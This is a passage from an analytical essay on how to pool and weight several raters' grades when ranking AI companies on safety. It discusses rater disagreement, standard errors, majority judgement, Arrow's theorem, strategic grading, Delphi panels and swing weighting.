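Trust-and-safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of the 350, and only the crowd did in 4%. These percentages fit two explanations. The crowd may have missed dangers that trained people noticed, which treats the label as an estimate, or the experts may have applied a stricter standard than most people want, which treats it as a settlement.

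Experts may also disagree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated the replies on eight factors, using a detailed five-point scale for each. Agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.147 overall and −0.203 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits.

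One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on boundaries, and explained in an interview that they gave high grades only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. With three raters, the study can't show how common such differences are, but it shows that shared training and a detailed scale may not remove them.

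Two other results matter for ratings that include catastrophes. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least on those about attention disorders, although the gap between suicide and attention disorders was only 0.14 points. Their scores for a harm's severity and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they hardly separated the two. Raters need to separate severity from likelihood when they judge tail risks, because an unlikely harm can still be enormous.

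### Noise or real difference

Alpha, like a mean or median, does not show why raters disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes that need different responses. Raters who misunderstand the task need better training and checks. Ambiguous instructions need to be clarified. If raters hold different values, the publisher has to decide how to accommodate them, and a majority vote may just silence the minority. Oesterling and colleagues accept that ambiguity and values overlap, since clarifying a word such as "equality" means choosing between views of it.

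Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's implicit rules from past labels. A program records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, are present in a text. Their method then fits a simple model for each rater that assumes a text is safe unless certain concepts count against it. These models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy. Oesterling and colleagues also applied them to DICES and found systematic differences in what demographic groups treated as unsafe. However, such models need far more labels from each rater than a panel grading nine companies provides.

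*NUTMEG* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is while keeping systematic differences between groups. The choice of groups matters because a view they don't capture could be mistaken for error. Demographic groups capture some of the differences. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women on average gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports a weak demographic signal in the DICES dataset. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual habits predict safety labels better than broad demographics do. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could therefore still leave out important values.

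If raters disagree mostly because of random error, averaging reduces that error and adding raters helps. If they disagree because they hold different standards, adding raters only makes the average of those standards more precise. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average matches no expert's judgement. The objection seems strong for boundaries, where a reply either reminds the user that it comes from an AI or does not. It is weaker for weights, because a fair compromise between two people often matches neither one's first choice.

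### What seven raters can show

Even when disagreement is pure noise, a small panel leaves a lot of it in the average. If raters' grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points, the standard error of the mean of seven grades is

0.7 / √7 ≈ 0.26.

The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.65 points on either side of the mean. A company with a mean of 2.0 (a C) could plausibly deserve anything from a D+ to a C+. For the AI Safety Index, 0.7 is an assumption, because the individual grades are confidential.

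Averaging six domains into an overall score may reduce the error. With all seven raters grading every domain, the standard error would fall to about 0.11 if their errors in different domains were unrelated, and would stay at 0.26 if a rater who was harsh in one domain was equally harsh in the others. But the Index's reviewers grade only some of the domains, which adds to the error.

These calculations treat the raters as a random sample of all suitable experts. They also leave out errors that the whole panel shares, which don't appear in the spread of its grades. If a shared error has a standard deviation of 0.4, the total uncertainty is √(0.26² + 0.4²), or about 0.48. Ten times as many raters would reduce it only to 0.41.

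Comparing two companies is a different problem, because the same people usually grade both. In the invented grades below, each company's average is the same in both scenarios. The scenarios differ only in which rater gave Y which grade.

| | Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Company Y, first scenario | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.67 |
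| Company Y, second scenario | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.67 |

In the first scenario, all seven raters grade X higher than Y, by about a third of a letter grade. In the second, four prefer X and three prefer Y. Treating the two sets of grades as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.39 for the gap of 0.33 in both scenarios, and would lead to the conclusion that X and Y are too close to separate. The correct method subtracts each rater's grade for Y from the same rater's grade for X and uses the spread of those differences, which gives a standard error of 0.02 in the first scenario and 0.55 in the second.

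If both companies' grades have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ across *n* raters, the standard error of the gap is √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*). Consistent differences in harshness between raters make ρ positive and cancel out of the comparison. These differences were large among the psychiatrists. The most lenient gave a higher grade than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower grade in only 15%. Alpha counts such differences as disagreement, even though they would not change a ranking if everyone graded every system.

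The Future of Life Institute could report the standard error of each gap between companies' scores in the Index, such as the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or how many reviewers graded one company higher than the other. It could do either without linking any grade to a named reviewer.

### Removing raters or votes

A simple check on a panel is to remove each rater in turn and recalculate the ranking. Removing one of *n* raters moves the mean away from that rater's grade by the distance between the grade and the original mean, divided by *n* − 1. If seven raters give a company a mean of 2.0 and one of them gave it an F, removing that rater raises the mean to 2.33, from a C to a C+. In the invented case with systems A, B and C, using equal weights, removing rater 1 or rater 2 leaves B first, but removing rater 3 puts C ahead of B.

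Very large groups of raters do not always avoid this problem. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − θ*j*)),

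where θ is a model's score. Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores.

Removing two of 57,477 votes moved the second-placed model into first place. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 and were almost tied. The two removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a loss to a far weaker opponent lowers a score up to twice as much as a loss to an equal.

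Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so their result does not mean that losing two random votes would change it. The votes were also historical and covered general preference instead of safety. Still, the study shows that a large number of votes does not make a near-tie meaningful. MT-bench, a comparison of six models with 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and raters may explain this, but a wider gap between the top models could also explain it.

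### Language models as stakeholders

Recruiting a broad panel is expensive, and a language model can play any number of stakeholders at little cost. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, tried this for Germany's energy transition. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played ten stakeholders, including industry, labour unions, consumers and environmental groups. It produced a set of weights for each stakeholder and one shared table of scores for four possible pathways to 2050. If *w*(*r*, *c*) is the weight that stakeholder *r* gives criterion *c*, the value of pathway *p* is

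V(*p*) = 1/*R* × Σ over stakeholders *r* of Σ over criteria *c* of [ *w*(*r*, *c*) × score(*p*, *c*) ],

where *R* is the number of stakeholders. The formula separates the two kinds of judgement in roughly the way a safety rating could, with common scores for the facts and individual weights for the priorities. Because the scores are common to all ten stakeholders, only the average of their weights affects the ranking.

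Ross and Ross kept transcripts of the simulated discussions, more than 250,000 words in total, so others can trace each decision. They also suggest varying the panel's membership to see how the choice of pathway changes. Designers of a safety rating could run similar simulations before asking real people to spend time on it, to find unclear criteria or objections they had missed.

But Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so their study does not show whether the preferences of the simulated unions or consumers match those of real ones. The ten simulated stakeholders also share one model's training and errors. By the reasoning behind the jury theorem, this makes them closer to one estimator than to ten, even if they are instructed to argue. Ross and Ross mention using several models instead, which might help somewhat, although models trained on similar text probably share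 many mistakes.

Using a simulated panel to settle disagreements between stakeholders has a more basic problem than inaccurate prediction. Even if a model predicted a union's weights perfectly, the union would not have agreed to let the model represent it. Real stakeholders can reject the list of criteria, bargain over the result, change their minds or refuse to take part. A ranking of AI companies would also have a conflict of interest if one of those companies had made the model that simulates the public.

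## Turning many raters' grades into one

A publisher that collects grades from several raters needs a rule for combining them into one. Different rules can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Suppose five raters grade two companies on the American scale, where a B is worth 3, a C 2 and an F 0. Company P gets three Bs and two Fs, and company Q gets five Cs. Q has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.8, but P has the higher median, 3 to 2.

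### Means and medians

The mean of *n* grades *g*1, …, *gn* is (*g*1 + … + *gn*)/*n*. It is the value of *m* that minimises the sum of squared distances, Σ(*gi* − *m*)², so a grade far from the others affects it strongly. The median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, Σ|*gi* − *m*|. For P, this sum is 6 at the median and 7.2 at the mean.

A mean requires a cardinal scale. Q has the higher mean only if a C is worth more than 1.8, and at 1.5, P would win by 1.8 to 1.5. A median requires only the order of the grades, so P stays ahead whatever numbers the publisher assigns to the letters. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, think grades for skaters, pianists or politicians are probably not evenly spaced, because an extra point tends to mean more near the top of a scale.

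Some grading systems try to correct for this. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki give the example of Danish schools, where the five passing grades are 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12. The uneven gaps are based on the share of passing students who should get each grade (10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%), so that equal stretches of the scale hold equal shares of students. A rating of nine companies has far too few cases to set its gaps this way.

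The choice between mean and median also depends on why two raters gave P an F. If they were careless or hostile, the median is better because it ignores how low they went. If all five raters are honest and their errors are random and similar in size, the mean is usually better because it uses more of the information. (In large panels with bell-shaped errors, the median's standard error is about 25% larger.)

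But the two raters may be the only ones who know that nobody at P has ever practised its emergency plan. In that case neither rule works well, because the mean dilutes their warning and the median discards it. If three raters on a panel of seven gave a company an F, the median would still be the lowest of the other four grades. This is a serious weakness for tail risks, where the first people to see a problem may well be a minority.

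If the pooled grade is a settlement between people with different priorities, there is a democratic argument for the median. Balinski and Laraki trace it to the English scientist Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1907 that a majority of voters would reject any estimate other than the middle one as too high or too low. For example, three of P's five raters would reject a grade of 1.8 as too low. The mean takes account of how strongly people object, which may be fairer to a minority with a great deal at stake, but it relies on everyone reporting the strength of their objections honestly.

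Many juries compromise by dropping the highest and lowest grades before averaging. This leaves P with 3, 3 and 0, which average 2.0, so the two companies tie.

### Majority judgement

Medians of letter grades often tie. Balinski and Laraki's rule, majority judgement, includes a way to break these ties. A company's main grade is its median or, if the number of grades is even, the lower of the two middle grades. When two companies tie, the publisher removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the medians of the remaining grades, repeating this until the medians differ.

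Suppose company R gets 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and company T gets 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Both have a median of 2. Removing a 2 from each leaves R with 4, 4, 1 and 1, and T with 3, 2, 2 and 0. The lower of the two middle grades is now 1 for R and 2 for T, so T wins. The tie-break favours agreement near the middle, which is why T can win with a mean of 1.8 against R's 2.4 and an F from one rater.

Balinski and Laraki tested the rule at a wine competition in the Bordeaux region in 2006, where small juries graded 1,247 wines from "Mediocre" to "Excellent". According to a preliminary evaluation, the rule separated the wines correctly, but the scale needed more than its five levels because 97% of the grades fell into three of them. An AI safety panel could have the same problem at the bottom of its scale. In the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, six of the nine companies got an F for Existential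 Safety, and the tie-break cannot separate companies whose grades are all F's.

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes that scientists choosing between theories use majority judgement across criteria as well as across people. Under this method, a company's main grade in a safety rating with six domains would be its fourth highest, so it could fail its two weakest domains completely without lowering that grade.

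### Ranks and majority cycles

Other rules use only the order in which each rater places the companies. The Borda count, which takes its name from the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points for rank:

Borda(*s*) = Σ over raters *r* of [ number of companies that *r* places below *s* ].

This method treats every step in a rater's ranking as equally large. With only P and Q, P wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose the publisher then adds a third company, Z, and all five raters grade it 1.

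| Company | Grades | Mean | Median | Borda, P and Q only | Borda, with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | – | 2 |

Q now beats P, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The two raters who gave P an F place Z between Q and P, so each of them gives Q an extra point over P. If the AI Safety Index used a rule like this, adding a weak company such as Mistral could change the order of the companies above it. The Index averages grades instead, so it avoids this particular problem.

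For years, figure skating's rules converted judges' scores into ranks, so one skater's performance could change the order of two others. Balinski and Laraki describe a case from the 1997 European Championships. Viacheslav Zagorodniuk was second and Philippe Candeloro third until Andrejs Vlascenko performed. Vlascenko finished sixth, but his performance caused Candeloro and Zagorodniuk to swap places.

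Pairwise majority compares two companies at a time, and the one that more raters prefer wins. P beats Q by three raters to two. The rule ignores how strongly raters prefer one company to another, so three small preferences for P (a B over a C) outweigh two large ones for Q (a C over an F). It may also fail to produce any ranking, as with these grades from three raters for systems K, L and M:

| | K | L | M |
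|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer K to L, raters 1 and 2 prefer L to M, and raters 2 and 3 prefer M to K. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and no system beats both of the others. If the publisher compares two systems and then compares the winner with the third, the third system always wins. The mean grades tie at 2.0, but K would have the highest mean if rater 1 gave it a 4, even though no rater's order would change.

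Cycles occur on real panels. Among the skaters competing for fourth place at a 2001 championship, Takeshi Honda beat Michael Weiss by five judges to four, Weiss beat Yamato Tamura by six to three, and Tamura beat Honda by five to four. On a safety panel too, a cycle is most likely among closely matched companies, whose order is also the hardest to settle in any other way.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule based only on rankings has some problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which for a safety rating would be:

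- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of the raters' rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every rater places one system above another, the result does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose preferences between systems the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of any two systems depends only on how the raters order those two.

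No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more systems. Pairwise majority fails social ordering, and the Borda count fails independence. A publisher might give up the first condition if its raters agreed on most of the order, but it would have to know that they agreed before choosing the rule.

Grades appear to avoid these problems. If a company's pooled grade depends only on the grades raters gave that company, adding Z cannot change the order of P and Q. The pooled grades are also points on a single scale, so they can't form a cycle. Means and medians both meet versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades.

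But numerical grades avoid Arrow's theorem only if raters mean roughly the same thing by them. Balinski and Laraki explain that when the economist Amartya Sen replaced Arrow's rankings with numerical utilities in 1970, the impossibility returned unless he assumed that different people's utilities were comparable. They prove a similar result for grades. If each rater may use a private scale, so that one rater's 3 may stand for less than another's 2, the only meaningful information in the grades is the order in which each rater ranks the systems, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

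### Whether letter grades are comparable

In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau shows how grades can mislead when raters set different thresholds. Mr. Easy gives a B for a score of 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and gives a D for anything up to 65%. Jack scores 63% with Easy and 88% with Measly, so he gets two B's. Jill scores 89% with Easy and 64% with Measly, so she gets a B and a D. Anyone who sees only the letters will prefer Jack, although Jill's average score is higher, at 76.5% to his 75.5%.

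Written standards should reduce this problem, but Morreau doubts they can remove it, because phrases such as "very good" or "high standards" also mean different things to different people. The rubric that Alaga and colleagues wrote for grading companies' safety frameworks is a good test. A B means that the company's effort "appears commensurate with the stakes", a C that it falls just short of this, and a D that it is not commensurate.

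Suppose two experts agree on every detail of a framework, but one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 10% and the other 0.1%. The first could reasonably give it a D and the second a B. The definition rightly ties effort to the stakes, but this makes each grade depend on the expert's own estimate of the risk. Alaga and colleagues expect that graders may find the six levels hard to tell apart and may score inconsistently. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored inconsistently despite a detailed scale and joint training.

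Narrower standards, such as SaferAI's checklist, make grades easier to compare but leave out much of what an expert could judge. A publisher that prefers broad grades could ask every reviewer to grade the same few invented companies before the real ones. A reviewer who graded all the invented companies lower than the other reviewers did would probably be using stricter thresholds.

Means and medians also require grades to be comparable in different ways. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are too lenient by two points with every company. After correction, P's grades are 1, 1, 3, 0 and 0, and Q's are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. The means fall to 1.0 and 1.2, but the gap stays at 0.2 because each rater's leniency had raised both companies' totals equally. The medians change from 3 and 2 to 1 and 2, which puts Q ahead. Differences in leniency therefore don't affect comparisons of means if everyone grades every company,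 but the gaps between grades must be the same for all raters. Medians can be used when the gaps are uneven, but raters must share the same thresholds for each grade.

Differences in raters' standards can be useful. Morreau's *Supergrading* describes a method for ranking items from grades on different scales, where diverse standards help to separate more items. If one rater passes any company with a published safety plan and another passes only companies that have tested theirs, the two together can distinguish three levels, while two raters with the same threshold can distinguish only two. This works if the publisher wants a ranking, but it does not make the meaning of the pooled letter grade any clearer.

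*The wisdom of collective grading* notes that groups with diverse knowledge and backgrounds will often also use grades differently. Adding, say, a labour organiser and a virologist to a panel would probably make it better informed, but might make its letter grades less comparable.

### Strategic grading

So far this section has assumed that raters report what they really think. But a rater who wants a particular result can do better by exaggerating, at least when the publisher uses the mean. Changing one grade by *x* moves the mean of *n* grades by *x*/*n*. If all seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index graded every domain, a reviewer who thought OpenAI deserved C's but gave it F's would lower its overall score by 2/7, or 0.29 points. That would put OpenAI below Google DeepMind, which trailed it by only 0.27 points in Summer 2026. Nothing suggests that any reviewer did this, but outsiders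 could not detect it because the individual grades are confidential.

Balinski and Laraki calculated from the scores of the 2001 skating championship that any one of the nine judges could have changed their scores so that the averages put the top six skaters in exactly the order that judge thought right. The judge could have done this by changing only the gaps between the skaters' scores, while still ranking them in the same order.

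The median gives raters fewer opportunities to shift the pooled grade by exaggerating. Suppose seven raters give a company 3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0. If the harshest rater replaces the 1.0 with a 0, the mean falls from 2.00 to 1.86 and the median remains 2.0. That rater could move the median only by giving a grade above 2.0, which would raise it. So a rater who only wants the pooled grade to be as close as possible to their own honest grade gains nothing by exaggerating.

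Balinski and Laraki measure a rule's weakness by adding the number of raters who could raise the pooled grade to the number who could lower it, in the worst case. With *n* raters, the total is 2*n* for the mean, since every rater can do both, and *n* + 1 for the median when *n* is odd. For a panel of seven, the totals are 14 for the mean and 8 for the median.

Even so, the median offers only limited protection. A rater with some other motive, such as a grudge or a financial interest, may report a grade far from their honest one. In the example above, if the rater who gave 3.0 switched to 0, the median would drop to 1.7. The effect can be much larger when a panel is split. Company P's grades are 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. If one of the three favourable raters switched to 0, the median would fall from 3 to 0, while the mean would fall only from 1.8 to 1.2.

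Exaggeration is even harder to prevent when raters care more about the ranking than the grades. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule of the kind they consider removes every incentive to exaggerate in that case. With the mean, a rater who thinks the wrong company is ahead can both lower that company's overall grade and raise its rival's, whereas with the median the rater may be able to do one or the other, but not both.

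Raters can exaggerate without meaning to. Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that wine judges choose an overall verdict first and then give points for individual qualities that add up to it. Reviewers who have already decided what they think of an AI company could easily do the same when they grade it across domains. Conflict-of-interest rules and requests for written reasons might help more than a different formula would.

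### Pooling reasons or verdicts

Sometimes raters have to judge whether a system is acceptable at all. Suppose they agree that it is acceptable only if its tests and its safeguards are both adequate, and then vote as follows:

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | System acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

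Every rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that no rule for connected questions like these can meet four conditions at once: accept every consistent combination of judgements, treat all raters alike, decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give complete and consistent answers.

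The publisher can pool the premises and derive the conclusion, which makes the system acceptable, or pool the conclusions directly, which makes it unacceptable. Pooling the premises makes the decision easier to explain, and a rejected company learns whether its tests or its safeguards were at fault. A publisher that pooled only the conclusions would have to tell this company that its system was unacceptable even though most raters approved of the tests and most approved of the safeguards.

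The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three raters judges each premise correctly 70% of the time and all their errors are independent. If the tests and safeguards are both adequate, pooling the premises accepts the system 61% of the time, and pooling the conclusions accepts it 49% of the time. If just one of them is adequate, pooling the premises wrongly accepts the system 17% of the time, compared with 11% for pooling the conclusions. A publisher that considers a false reassurance much worse than a false alarm may reasonably prefer to pool the conclusions.

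Another option is to pool the premises but require larger majorities. If more than three quarters of the raters accept each of the two premises, then more than half must accept both, and the contradiction cannot arise. With only three raters, all three would have to accept each premise, so any one of them could block a system, which would make strategic voting more powerful. Strategic voting is already possible with ordinary majorities. Rater 2, who wants the system rejected because of its safeguards, could get that result by also voting against the tests.

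The AI Safety Index first pools the raters' grades within each domain, which is closer to pooling premises. Because it currently uses averages, the result is the same whether it combines raters or domains first. The order would matter if the Future of Life Institute added a minimum standard, such as a rule that no company can pass overall without a passing grade for Existential Safety.

### The Delphi method

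All of these rules treat the grades as fixed, whereas the Delphi method lets raters revise them. In the version Alaga and colleagues propose for safety frameworks, experts first grade each criterion privately and give reasons. They then receive the pooled grades with anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop and decide whether to change their grades. The organisers can repeat these steps until the group agrees.

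*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommends Delphi to AI companies, mostly for collecting forecasts (a later section covers pooling probabilities). Delphi's advantages include combining different viewpoints and letting experts take part remotely and anonymously.

How much Delphi can help depends on why the raters disagree. If two of them gave company P an F because they knew that nobody had practised its emergency plan, they could tell the other three, who might lower their grades. If the raters had different definitions of "preparation", the discussion could reveal this and the organisers could split the criterion in two. But if they agreed on the facts and definitions and differed only in priorities, there would be no particular reason for their grades to converge.

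Agreement can also increase without any gain in accuracy. Suppose that P's grades change from 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0 to 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 after the workshop. The spread is much smaller, and the mean rises from 1.8 to 2.6. The change is an improvement if the two F's were mistakes and a loss if those raters had a good reason that they did not feel able to defend, but the final grades are the same in both cases.

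The experimental evidence for the Delphi method is moderately favourable. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the method and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements, but not consistently better than other structured methods. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how far the results apply to experts judging AI catastrophes, where nobody can check the answers.

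Research on social influence gives more reason for caution. *The marginal majority effect* covers experiments in which people chose between two options, some after learning how popular each was and others without knowing. It examines how much more likely people become to choose an option when its support grows from a minority to a majority. If this effect is strong enough, it can cause lock-in, where the option fewer people would choose on their own keeps its majority because it already has one. A Delphi panel that learns the majority's grade receives a similar signal, though these experiments were not Delphi studies and some concerned political opinions.

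Alaga and colleagues also worry that participants may move towards the "leading" experts instead of the best arguments. This seems most likely in their workshop, where participants can see who is making each argument, even though the earlier summaries are anonymous. Organisers could keep the whole discussion written and anonymous, and circulate the reasons for each grade before revealing how many raters chose it. They could also ask everyone who changes a grade to name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and publish the first-round spread of grades next to the final one.

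## Setting the weights and combining the criteria

After pooling, a publisher has one score for each system on each criterion. The publisher must still decide how many points on one criterion make up for a lost point on another, and whether low scores on some criteria should count against a system however well it does on the rest. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings both use the weighted sum from the first section, which multiplies a system's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results.

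### When a sum is the right formula

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the American decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when a sum like this can represent a person's preferences. With three or more criteria, the main condition is mutual preferential independence. Take any two systems that differ on some criteria and are equal on the rest. Which one the person prefers must not depend on the level at which they are equal. (With only two criteria, a sum needs a somewhat stricter condition.)

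Safety criteria can easily fail this test. Suppose a publisher grades companies on monitoring, emergency plans and disclosure. If a company monitors its systems well, a rater might give up 20 points of disclosure for 30 points of emergency planning. If the company barely monitors anything, nobody would know when to start the emergency plan, so the same rater might prefer to keep the disclosure points. No set of weights can represent both choices, because a weighted sum values that trade the same way whatever the monitoring score.

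The publisher could merge monitoring and planning into one criterion, such as the ability to detect and stop an incident, and let experts judge how the two work together. It could also add a term for their product to the score, so that each makes the other more valuable. For two safeguards that do the same job, the product term would be negative, since a second filter adds little if the first rarely fails.

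Criteria can be independent in this sense even if they are statistically correlated. A weighted sum could still be correct even if companies with good monitoring nearly always have good plans too. But if two criteria measure the same thing under different names, the sum counts it twice.

### What a weight measures

The weights set how many points on one criterion make up for a point lost on another, so they have to change when either criterion's scale changes. In the invented example from the first section, equal weights gave systems B, C and A overall scores of 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5. The publisher might rescale each criterion before weighting it, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 10, as is common in composite indices.

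| System | Everyday harms | Rescaled | Catastrophe preparation | Rescaled | Overall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 |

C no longer beats A, although both weights are still one half. The rescaling stretched a 4-point range on everyday harms and a 5-point range on catastrophe preparation to the same length, so an original point on everyday harms now counts for more than one on catastrophe preparation. To make the original points count equally again, the publisher would have to set the weights in proportion to the ranges, at 4/9 for everyday harms and 5/9 for catastrophe preparation. C would then beat A by 5.6 to 4.4.

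This is why "How important is catastrophe preparation?" is the wrong question for setting a weight. It does not specify a range, so a rater would give the same answer for both versions of the table, which could be right for only one of them. A rater who thinks nothing matters more than preventing a catastrophe should still give the criterion a small weight if the document at the top of its scale is only slightly better than the one at the bottom.

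The range of a criterion's scores also limits how much it can affect the ranking. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the grades for Existential Safety run only from F to D+, while those for Governance and Accountability run from F to B. With equal weights, the first domain can separate two companies' overall scores by about 0.2 points and the second by 0.5. This is acceptable if an A means equally good performance in both domains, but readers who see equal weights may expect equal influence.

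### A swing-weighting example

Swing weighting makes each scale's range part of the question. The publisher describes the bottom and top of each scale, and the rater imagines a company at the bottom of all of them. The rater picks the criterion they would most want to move from bottom to top. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the rater scores the other swings in proportion to it. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives the weights.

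| Criterion | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe preparation | No emergency plan | Plan that outsiders have tested | 100 | 0.500 |
| Everyday harms | Model assists with 20% of harmful requests | Model assists with 1% | 60 | 0.300 |
| Whistleblowing | No protection | Independent channel and a ban on retaliation | 25 | 0.125 |
| Disclosure | No documentation | Full documentation for every model | 15 | 0.075 |

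The rater can check the points for consistency. The three smaller swings add up to 100 points, the same as the swing in catastrophe preparation, so the rater should be indifferent between making that improvement alone and making the other three together. If that seems wrong, some of the points need to change.

Now suppose every company in the rating already has a written plan, so the publisher moves the bottom of the first scale from "no emergency plan" to "untested plan". If the rater thinks having any plan provides 70% of the benefit, the remaining swing is worth 30 points. The total drops to 130, and the weight on catastrophe preparation falls from 0.50 to 0.23. Everyday harms now has the largest weight, at 0.46, even though the rater's views have not changed.

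Swing weighting takes more effort than asking raters how important each criterion is, and raters have to think about companies that may not exist. They also have to estimate facts. To judge what a tested emergency plan is worth, for example, they need some idea of how likely an emergency is and how much the plan would help.

### Quicker ways to set weights

Equal weights require no survey, but they depend on how the publisher divides up the criteria. *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital choosing between an accurate diagnostic system and one that protects privacy better. With equal weights on accuracy and privacy, the more private system wins by 3.5 to 3.0 on a four-point scale. A later version of the example, in *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026), adds fairness, on which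 the more private system also does better. Equal weights would then double its lead, to 3.67 against 2.67, partly because accuracy's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third.

Dividing 100 points among the criteria makes raters trade one criterion off against another. If the instructions describe both ends of every scale, the result should be close to swing weights. If they mention only importance, the points have the same defect as any other importance score. The method also becomes crude with long lists. SaferAI's 65 criteria, for example, would get an average of about 1.5 points each.

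Raters may find it easier to rank the swings than to score each one. *Surrogate Weight Research* reviews formulas that generate weights from limited information, such as a ranking, and finds that no single approach is best in all contexts. One well-known formula averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For four criteria it gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, which is close to the weights in the swing example. But if a rater gave the four swings 100, 95, 90 and 85 points, the weights would be nearly equal, and the formula would still assign 0.52 to the first.

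Some methods derive the weights from the scores instead of consulting raters. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compares eight ways of setting weights and classes the three that do this as "objective". One of them, entropy weighting, gives more weight to criteria on which the systems' scores vary more. This helps to separate the systems, but it would be a poor guide to safety, because if nine companies were all equally unprepared for a catastrophe, catastrophe preparation would get a weight of zero.

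### Nineteen researchers weigh driverless cars

These problems arose in practice at a workshop at North Carolina State University on 21 February 2020. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) report in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* how 19 researchers, mostly engineers, philosophers and political scientists, judged four policies there. The policies were to keep the present transport system, let companies introduce driverless cars without regulation, allow regulated private ownership, and allow only regulated commercial fleets.

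The researchers considered 13 harms and eight benefits, from road deaths and lost driving jobs to scientific progress. Before each new survey, the organisers briefed them on the results of the last one. The researchers scored the harms and benefits of the policies first on a four-point scale and then on a ten-point scale. They also weighted all 21 impacts by importance, using any numbers they liked. Dubljevic and colleagues then rescaled each person's numbers to add up to 100.

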